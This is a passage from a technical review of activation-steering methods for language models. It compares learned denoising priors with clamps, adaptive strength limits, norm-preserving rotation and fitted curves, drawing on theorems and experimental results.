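If there was no edit, the edited activation h' equals the original activation h, and the output is exactly h. The original activation reaches the output without passing through the noise, so the information limit no longer applies to it. For Gaussian data, where F is linear apart from the noise, this keeps all of h and filters only the steering vector. This method takes twice the computation, and its output may not be plausible because it no longer comes directly from the denoiser.

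### When no plausible activation has the requested coordinate

An exact constraint on the steering coordinate can make it impossible to keep the edited activation within the natural distribution. If the coordinates of natural activations along the steering direction v never exceed R and the experimenter requests c > R, every vector that meets the request is at least c − R away from every natural activation. Adjustments perpendicular to v can't lower this minimum, because they don't change the coordinate.

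Real coordinates rarely have a sharp limit, but the same conflict appears gradually. Suppose natural steering coordinates follow a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. Any set of activations whose average coordinate is c then has a KL divergence from natural activations of at least c²/(2s²). This also follows from the chain rule, because the KL divergence for the coordinate alone can't exceed the divergence for the whole vector. The minimum is 2 nats at two standard deviations and 50 at ten. Even a perfect conditional prior couldn't go below this minimum, and at ten standard deviations a learned one would have no examples from which to estimate the rest of the activation.

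Strong steering can push the coordinate along v beyond the range of natural activations. For Llama 8B, steering at r = 1.6 gives a coordinate of 18.56 if h is perpendicular to v. A natural activation with that coordinate would need a length of at least 18.56, but the average length is 11.6. If lengths vary as little in Llama 8B as in the models that Dalili and colleagues studied, practically no natural activation has that coordinate, so a correction can't both preserve it and return to the manifold. The fluent text that Luo and colleagues obtained at r = 1.6 may therefore depend on the correction being free to weaken the edit.

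Clamping the coordinate to a range, as Eshraghi and colleagues do, avoids requesting impossible values if the range comes from natural activations. It still doesn't guarantee that the value suits the prompt, because a value that is ordinary in some texts may never occur in others. If "plausible" means reachable, however, almost every requested value is impossible, even well within the natural range, because only finitely many activations are reachable.

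### What formal guarantees assume

Some recent theorems do guarantee that a denoiser preserves or restores a data manifold. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, study how to push an image toward a goal while a sampler runs. They pass the push g backward through the denoiser, which multiplies it by the transpose of the denoiser's derivative J. Suppose that the data are Gaussian on a flat subspace and that the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The ideal denoiser is then x̂ = κUUᵀx for some number κ, so

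Jᵀg = κUUᵀg

UUᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, so the push has no component outside it. An experimenter could project a steering vector in the same way. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only the added push, not the sampler's whole path, and it doesn't extend to nonlinear denoisers. A push within the subspace can also be far too long, since a flat subspace extends without limit.

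For the same kind of flat data, Zhang and colleagues show that the ideal denoiser minimises the sum of two penalties. The first is the squared distance from the input. The second is weighted by σ² and grows as the output becomes more unusual for the data. They also find that each step of their sampler shrinks the part of the vector outside the subspace by the same fraction, so that part never quite reaches zero. The proofs assume an exact denoiser and data that faithfully represent the set of acceptable outputs.

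Learned networks come closer to practice in Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*. They consider n training pairs of clean and noisy vectors in D dimensions, where the clean vectors lie on a smooth compact surface of dimension m. The *reach* τ of the surface is the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. Let ρ² be the expected squared length of the noise and q a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is below qτ, the expected squared error is at most the sum of three terms:

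- *A training term*, proportional to D² log³D × n^(−2/(m+2)) × log⁴n, which shrinks once the training set is large enough.
- *A tangential term*, 4mρ²/((1 − q)²D), from noise that moves a point along the surface. The network can't remove this noise, because the moved point looks natural too.
- *A tail term*, exponentially small in D, for the rare cases in which the noise carries a point too far from the surface.

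The second term is encouraging for steering, since an edit along the surface should survive for the same reason. But at t = 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions, ρ is 64, so the surface's reach would have to exceed 64. A closed surface inside a ball can't have a reach larger than the ball's radius, and typical standardised activations are only about 64 from the centre. The surface would have to be about as gently curved as a sphere around the whole cloud of activations, which seems very unlikely. Even at t = 0.2, the reach would have to exceed 16.

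The training term doesn't give a useful guarantee for a billion activations and a surface of 20 dimensions either. The factors listed above multiply to about 3 × 10^14, while the squared length of a typical activation is about 4,096, and the theorem doesn't specify the remaining constant. Because of the factor log⁴n, adding data would increase the term until the training set reached about 10^19 activations.

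If the data lie on several surfaces that cross, Yan and colleagues need a fourth term, proportional to the share of clean data near the crossings. More training data doesn't reduce this term. In their example with handwritten digits, they added two different samples of equally strong noise to the same image of a 1, and the network restored one copy as a 1 and the other as a 7. Both outputs were plausible digits, but the second was no longer the digit in the original image.

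Language-model activations may not form a single surface either. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations occupy separate basins, and that successive layers pull slightly disturbed activations back into them. The paper reports that when spheres of artificial activations passed through layers 16 to 20, the space around a pair of natural activations took on a two-lobed shape. It also suggests that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. If so, a large change within a basin might leave the behaviour intact while a small one near a boundary reverses it, so a bound on distance would be a poor guide to whether a correction preserves the behaviour.

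| Assumption | Whether it holds for a learned activation prior |
|---|---|
| The denoiser is exact | No, because a finite network trained on finite data has some error |
| Natural activations lie on a flat subspace or a smooth compact surface | Unknown, and separate basins would complicate it |
| The noise is small compared with the reach | Probably not at t = 0.5 |
| Training finds the best possible network | Nobody can verify this for a large network |
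| Inputs are natural activations plus Gaussian noise | No, because steering adds the same direction every time |

The last assumption is the hardest to fix. Yan and colleagues bound the average error over noisy copies of natural data, but a steered activation can be so rare among those copies that even a very large error on it would barely change the average.

Training the denoiser on the corruption it will face gives a stronger guarantee. *ADBM* (2024) does this for attacked images, with the clean image as the target. It proves that the expected distance between the output and the clean image is at most a constant times the training loss, even with a single denoising step. According to the paper, no guarantee this strong is available for DiffPure, which never trains on attacks. But if a denoiser were trained on steered activations with the original activations as targets, the theorem would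 guarantee that the correction removes the edit. A useful guarantee would require every training target to be natural and also show the intended behaviour.

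## Whether a learned correction beats simpler constraints

An experimenter can limit the damage from steering without a learned prior by clamping the steering coordinate, capping the steering strength, keeping the activation's length fixed, or steering along a curve fitted to natural activations. All of these take much less compute than running a large denoiser on every token, so a learned correction is worthwhile only if it gives better text for the same steering effect.

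A fair test would compare methods at settings where the concept appears equally strongly in the output, not at the same steering strength. It should use steering directions that were absent from the training of any learned correction network, since the network could have memorised the ones it saw. It should also include runs without steering, to check whether the correction changes the text by itself.

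Comparisons should also account for computation. Luo and colleagues need as much computation for one corrected answer from Llama 8B as it would take to generate nine uncorrected answers and keep the best. None of the comparisons below meets all of these conditions.

### The hard clamp

A hard clamp needs only a steering vector and a target value, and takes a few thousand multiplications per token. *Cheap learned priors for activation steering* is the most direct test of whether a learned prior can improve on it. This small study of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, has not been peer reviewed and is known mainly from the model cards published with its trained networks. *Learned activation priors for steering GPT-2 small* lists six networks of 16 to 60 million parameters, including unconditional priors of two sizes. Each network learned its training task well, but none beat the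 hard clamp on text quality when the steering coordinate was held fixed.

The main candidate was the flow described in *Constraint-Preserving Tangent Flow (16.5M) for GPT-2 small activations*, which adds and removes noise only at right angles to the steering vector. It was trained on 32 million activations. In the first test, this kind of noise raised GPT-2's loss by about 1.31 nats, and the flow reversed 77% of that increase. In the second, the flow was meant to repair hard-clamped activations without changing their steering coordinate. The loss was 0.006 nats higher than with the clamp alone (95% interval 0.002 to 0.011), and the flow didn't help in any of the 30 combinations of settings.

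A difference of 0.006 nats changes perplexity by only 0.6%, so the correction didn't help, but it did little harm. The clamp raised the loss by only 0.003 to 0.054 nats, which left very little to repair. The noise in the first test raised it at least 24 times as much. The result is good evidence against correcting mild clamps on GPT-2 with a small prior. It is much weaker evidence about strong edits, where Luo and colleagues found the largest gains.

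Larger corrections did more harm:

| Average size of the correction | Added loss compared with the clamp (nats) |
|---|---|
| 7.09 | 0.006 |
| 16.81 | 0.054 |
| 29.58 | 0.346 |

According to the card, a bigger network wouldn't help, because the harm depends on the size of the correction rather than its quality. This is plausible but untested, since hardware failures ended an attempt to train a 60-million-parameter tangent flow. If the larger corrections came from higher noise levels, they would also have erased more information about the prompt, and some of that loss would occur with any denoiser. A better prior might still choose more useful corrections of the same size.

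In a further test, the flow's loss averaged 0.060 nats higher than that of ordinary additive steering, and the flow improved only two of eight directions. With no steering, however, the flow lowered the loss by 0.070 nats, so it made the text more predictable regardless of any edit. After subtracting this shift, the flow's loss is 0.130 nats higher than that of additive steering. A similar shift could explain part of the improvement in fluency that Luo and colleagues found.

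The directions in these tests were not used in training, but the project never used the final set it had reserved for evaluation. The two cards also differ on whether the activations come from before or after layer 7. Scale is a more serious limitation. The prior for Llama 8B has about 200 times as many parameters as the tangent flow and was trained on about 30 times as many activations.

### Denoisers trained on steering errors

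One could train a denoiser on artificial steering errors instead of random noise. Several small projects have tried this on GPT-2 or Gemma, and at least three of them came from the same course assignment. The projects are unreviewed, and their model cards give few details about the experiments.

The *Steering Denoiser* for GPT-2 small has 11.7 million parameters and was trained on 758,038 activations from layer 6. During training, errors that were multiples of 256 SAE directions were added to these activations, and the model learned to recover the originals. At evaluation, it received an edited activation and returned a replacement in one step. The tests used 32 prompts and six SAE features absent from training. Edit strength is measured relative to the median activation norm.

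| Method | Relative strength | Perplexity | Rate at which the concept appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 121.5 | – |
| Plain addition | 1.0 | 193 | 0.161 |
| Addition and denoiser | 0.75 | 151 | 0.176 |

The denoiser gave a concept rate 0.015 higher, with 22% lower perplexity. This is the best result for a small denoiser, and it comes close to a comparison at equal effect. The card gives no confidence intervals, though, and the difference in concept rate could easily be noise. Repetition also lowers perplexity, and GPT-2's text usually fails under strong steering by becoming repetitive.

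This denoiser's training rewarded it for removing the edit completely, so it is surprising that it preserves the concept at all. On new errors along its 256 training directions, it left less than 0.1% of the squared error. It therefore works with other directions because it generalises incompletely, and it would probably undo an edit along a direction it was trained on. *Steering Denoiser for GPT-2 Small*, a separate project, tries to avoid this by penalising changes in the model's later predictions and requiring the denoiser to retain the steered feature, but its card reports no results.

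The same architecture trained on Gaussian noise didn't beat plain steering at any level of perplexity. This doesn't contradict the results for the large prior, which was also trained on Gaussian noise. Luo and colleagues added noise to the edited activation before denoising it in 20 steps, whereas the small network had to treat the edit as noise. They also used a much larger network and over 1,000 times as many activations.

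Another project, *GPT-2 steering denoiser*, trained a two-layer network on artificial corruptions of activations from Wikipedia text. The network didn't improve the concept-fluency curve over additive steering. The positive GPT-2 result may therefore depend heavily on how the training errors were made.

The approach failed on Gemma 2 2B. The *Steering Denoiser* for this model has 95.1 million parameters and was trained with a different recipe for artificial errors. A language model scored four answers to each of ten questions from 0 to 100, both for how evil and for how coherent they were.

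| Method | Evil, strength 0.5 | Coherence, strength 0.5 | Evil, strength 1 | Coherence, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 14.3 | 56.9 | 13.0 | 21.8 |
| Addition with the norm matched | 8.5 | 53.1 | 12.6 | 22.4 |
| Addition and denoiser | 10.5 | 51.6 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Concept-preserving denoiser | 11.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Plain addition beat both versions of the denoiser on both scores. But even plain addition hardly produced the evil persona, so there was little steering to preserve. The test used layer 12, and in a later sweep, layer 8 worked better. The denoiser had also been trained on ordinary text but was tested on conversations.

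To find out why it failed, the project measured what the networks did to activations steered along a new direction.

| Network | Size of the correction at strength 1 | Share of length kept at strength 3 | Angle turned at strength 3 | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 256 SAE directions | 0.232 | 93% | 12° | Better |
| Gemma, 256 directions | 0.025 | 99% | 13° | None |
| Gemma, other recipe | 0.608 | 25% | 64° | Worse |

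The harmful network removed three quarters of the activation's length at high strength. The card attributes this to regression to the mean: when the input is very far from anything natural, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is close to the average activation, which carries no information about the edit or the prompt.

The Gemma network trained on 256 directions seems to have memorised them. Its training error was even lower than that of the successful GPT-2 network, but it barely changed activations steered along other directions. Testing it only on the training directions would not have revealed this failure. The 256 directions cover at most a ninth of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, compared with a third of GPT-2's.

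The project had predicted a null result because steering damages the two models differently. GPT-2 starts to repeat itself, while the perplexity of Gemma's text rises 25-fold without repetition. But the training errors also seem to matter, since the other recipe produced nearly identical corrections on both models. No Gemma network made the moderate corrections that worked on GPT-2, so whether they would help Gemma is still unknown.

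### Limits on steering strength

An experimenter can also choose the steering strength separately for each token and keep the rest of the edit unchanged. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest strength that keeps an activation within the range seen in examples of the desired behaviour.

The steering vector v is the difference between the mean last-token activations for prompts where the model shows the behaviour and prompts where it doesn't. Each activation's Mahalanobis distance from the desired class is computed after projecting the activations onto the principal components that account for 40% of the variation. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of this distance among activations in that class.

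The best strength then has a simple formula. Rescale the projected activations so that the desired class has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and let p and q be the activation and steering vector after this change. The limit requires ‖p + αq‖² ≤ ε². Solving for the largest α gives

α = (−p·q + √((p·q)² − ‖q‖²(‖p‖² − ε²)))/‖q‖²

If the expression under the root is negative, no strength brings the activation within the limit, so the method uses α = −p·q/‖q‖², which brings it as close as possible. The method edits only the layers where v separates the two classes well enough.

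In one dimension, this is the same as a hard clamp. If the desired class has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, the upper limit is about 6.96, and the method moves every activation to it, raising an activation at 0 and lowering one at 8. Activations therefore end up at the far edge of the class instead of its centre. With more dimensions, the method pushes less when the activation is already unusual in other ways.

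Vogels and colleagues compared the method with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a DiffMean vector at a fixed strength, and with MERA, which adapts the strength using a linear classifier. They scored each method by the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrected. For example, raising the proportion of suitable answers from 40% to 70% gives a score of 0.5. A negative score means steering spoiled answers that were already suitable. The table averages their results for free-form text over six models and three tasks.

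| Method | Steering effect | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The adaptive method had by far the largest effect, with slightly higher perplexity than CAA. Increasing CAA's strength to 1.5 worsened both its effect and its perplexity, so a stronger fixed edit evidently wouldn't have matched the adaptive method. However, nearly all of the advantage came from the hallucination and short-sighted choice tasks. On refusal, the effects were almost equal (0.86 for the adaptive method and 0.84 for CAA at strength 1), and CAA had lower perplexity (5.1 compared with 5.8).

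The choice of layers may also explain part of the gain. On the smaller Gemma model, the adaptive method's average strength across layers and tokens was 1.5 to 4 times that of CAA at strength 1. A fairer comparison would apply CAA at the same layers and test it at a range of strengths.

The limit is a rough test of plausibility. It ignores the directions that account for the remaining 60% of the variation, so an activation could pass while being very abnormal along one of them. It is also fitted to the last token of prompts but applied throughout the answer. When Vogels and colleagues varied the limit, a looser one gave slightly stronger steering. They didn't report perplexity for that test, so the results don't show how well the limit preserves text quality.

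Despite these gaps, In-Distribution Steering is an important alternative to a learned prior. If the large prior helps mainly by weakening edits where they are too strong, this method could do the same with a few matrix multiplications and no denoiser. But it can't adjust the activation in directions other than v, because its output always lies on the line h + αv.

### Rotation that preserves the norm

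Some methods turn an activation toward the steering vector without lengthening it. They assume that the activation's direction carries the concept and that its usual length keeps the text fluent. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Let v be a steering vector of length 1, and let w be the unit vector that points along the part of h perpendicular to v. Rotation replaces h with

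‖h‖(γv + √(1 − γ²)w)

where γ is the chosen cosine between the new activation and v. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a relative strength of about 1 if h is initially perpendicular to v. Aparin and Gaintseva compared this with *matched addition*, which adds just enough of v to each activation to reach the same cosine. Matched addition leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged, so it is a hard clamp with a separate value for each token.

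For an activation of length 10 that starts perpendicular to v, a cosine of 0.7 gives:

| Method | Steering coordinate | Length of the rest | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, then lengthening by 20% | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Matched addition | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

Because all three outputs point in the same direction, the comparison isolates the effect of length.

An activation's direction seems to carry the concept. Linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while classifiers that used only the length were close to chance. But at high cosines, rotation, which keeps the length fixed, raised perplexity much more than matched addition did and lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions. Lengthening the rotated activation by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of about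 1.8 at a cosine of 0.7 and changed task scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

The largest increase tested, 20%, gave the lowest perplexity at that cosine in every run, so an even longer activation might have done better. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia passages, not the fluency of the text it generates. The comparison is still useful because the methods use the same direction and have similar effects on the task.

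Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong concept in an activation of fixed length leaves too little capacity for other information. But the concept takes up the same share of the activation at every length, which weakens this explanation. Steering may instead disturb the updates that later layers add, and a longer activation may dilute the disturbance. That would also explain why length matters even though it carries little information about the concept.

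In another comparison, restoring the original norm after ordinary addition at a fixed strength made little difference to the results. Rotating every activation by a fixed angle, which also preserves the norm, led to much higher perplexity at large strengths. Preserving the norm therefore isn't enough to keep the text stable, and how the edit is distributed across tokens also matters.

These results make it less likely that the large prior helps only by restoring activations to a typical norm. The Gemma project also found no benefit from matching the norm. But Aparin and Gaintseva edited activations three quarters of the way through each model, while Luo and colleagues edited them near the middle, which leaves more layers to process the change. All the methods also used DiffMean directions, so the results may not hold for SAE features.

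### Fitted subspaces and curves

Some concepts have an order, like numbers, or form a cycle, like the days of the week. If their activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through a region with few natural activations. An experimenter who can identify the curve can steer along it without modelling any other activations.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. Using lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, they averaged the model's activations for each mean and fitted a smooth curve, called a spline, through the averages.

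They then steered the model from a mean of 300 toward 500. Moving halfway along the straight line to the activations for 700 shifted the predicted mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along the spline changed the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. This is better evidence for the manifold hypothesis than a fluency score, because it shows a measurable side effect of the straight edit that following natural activations avoids.

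Sarfati and colleagues didn't need to label the data in this experiment separately, because they generated the lists and knew their true means. They also tried a method based on a family of linear classifiers, each sensitive to a different mean, but it kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Both tests involve numbers, and it isn't obvious how to define a similar curve for honesty or a writing style.

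*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) extends the idea to tasks such as naming the day that falls a given number of days after Monday. It reports that distances along the activation curve match distances between the output distributions that those activations produce. A small step along the curve should therefore produce a small change in behaviour, and behaviour should stay natural at intermediate points. Fitting the spline requires activations labelled by answer, the order of the answers, and a decision about whether the curve closes into a loop, as it does for days and months but not for letters and ages.

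Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to remove the need for these labels. They trained an encoder, a network that maps activations to a new space, so that distances in that space match differences in the model's output probabilities. Measuring those differences requires a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but no label for each prompt. They then searched for the path between two activations that is shortest in the encoder's space. This path bends to avoid unnecessary changes in the model's behaviour.

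The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks. The first three columns show how far the outputs along the path were from natural outputs, so lower is better. The last two show the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task and number of answers | Line | Spline | Encoder | Target, line or spline | Target, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days, 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
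| Months, 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters, 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages, 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The encoder's path ended with a higher probability for the target in every task. Its outputs were more natural for days and months, but less natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the line and spline looked natural on the larger tasks partly because they barely changed the model's behavior. An unedited model would also score well on naturalness, so a fair test has to compare methods at the same steering effect.

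The methods also changed different parts of the activation. The line and spline replaced only its components in 64 principal directions and kept the rest from the original prompt. The encoder method replaced all 4,096 coordinates. When Oozeer and colleagues restricted their encoders to the same 64 directions, none did better than the straight line in the completed tests. The encoder method's advantage may therefore come from replacing the whole activation and have little to do with the curved path. A straight line through the full space would test this, but Oozeer and colleagues left that for future work.

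For days of the week, they also calculated the path directly from changes in the language model's output. It differed from the encoder's path by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints and gave the same scores. They take this as evidence that the encoder learned the right geometry. But the paths would also agree if both searches stayed close to a shared starting path, so the missing comparison with a straight line matters here too. The direct calculation took about three minutes per pair on a GPU, compared with 30 seconds for the encoder. Both are fast enough for a few planned edits but far too slow to repeat for every token of an answer.

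Fitted curves are better suited to experiments on a known variable than to open-ended steering. A spline specifies which activations lie between Monday and Thursday, but a general prior can't because it treats every day as equally plausible. However, each new concept needs its own examples and curve, while one prior can correct any edit at its layer.

### Which comparisons with a large prior are missing

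Luo and colleagues compared their correction with plain addition in all three steering tests. Shi and colleagues tested their text-conditioned prior against several other steering methods, but not against a hard clamp or a distribution-based limit on strength.

Hinjos and Urcelay's protein experiments come closer to testing a simple constraint, because they restored the activation's norm both with and without the correction, and the correction still increased the steering effect.

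For text, the main comparisons are still missing:

| Alternative to a large prior | What a comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Hard clamp at the corrected steering coordinate | Whether changes in other directions improve the text |
| In-Distribution Steering | Whether adapting the strength to each token is enough |
| Rotation with adjustable length | Whether the gain comes from the activation's length |
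| Spline through labelled activations | Whether a general prior can find a curve without labels |
| Small denoiser trained on steering errors | Whether the gain requires billions of parameters |
| Best of nine uncorrected answers | Whether the extra computation is better spent elsewhere |

Sarfati and colleagues mention projection with a learned prior as an alternative to their curves, but they don't test it. Their number task would suit this test well because the correct output distribution is known. A prior could correct the activation halfway along the straight line, and the spread of the model's predictions would show whether the activation had returned to the curve. But the correction might also move the activation along the curve toward 300 or 700, which would give a normal spread but the wrong mean.

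The hard clamp and the adaptive limit would be the easiest to add to the existing Llama 8B tests, because neither requires training another network and both could use the same steering vectors, prompts and judge. The tests should include relative strengths of 1 and above, because in the GPT-2 study a mild clamp left almost nothing to correct.
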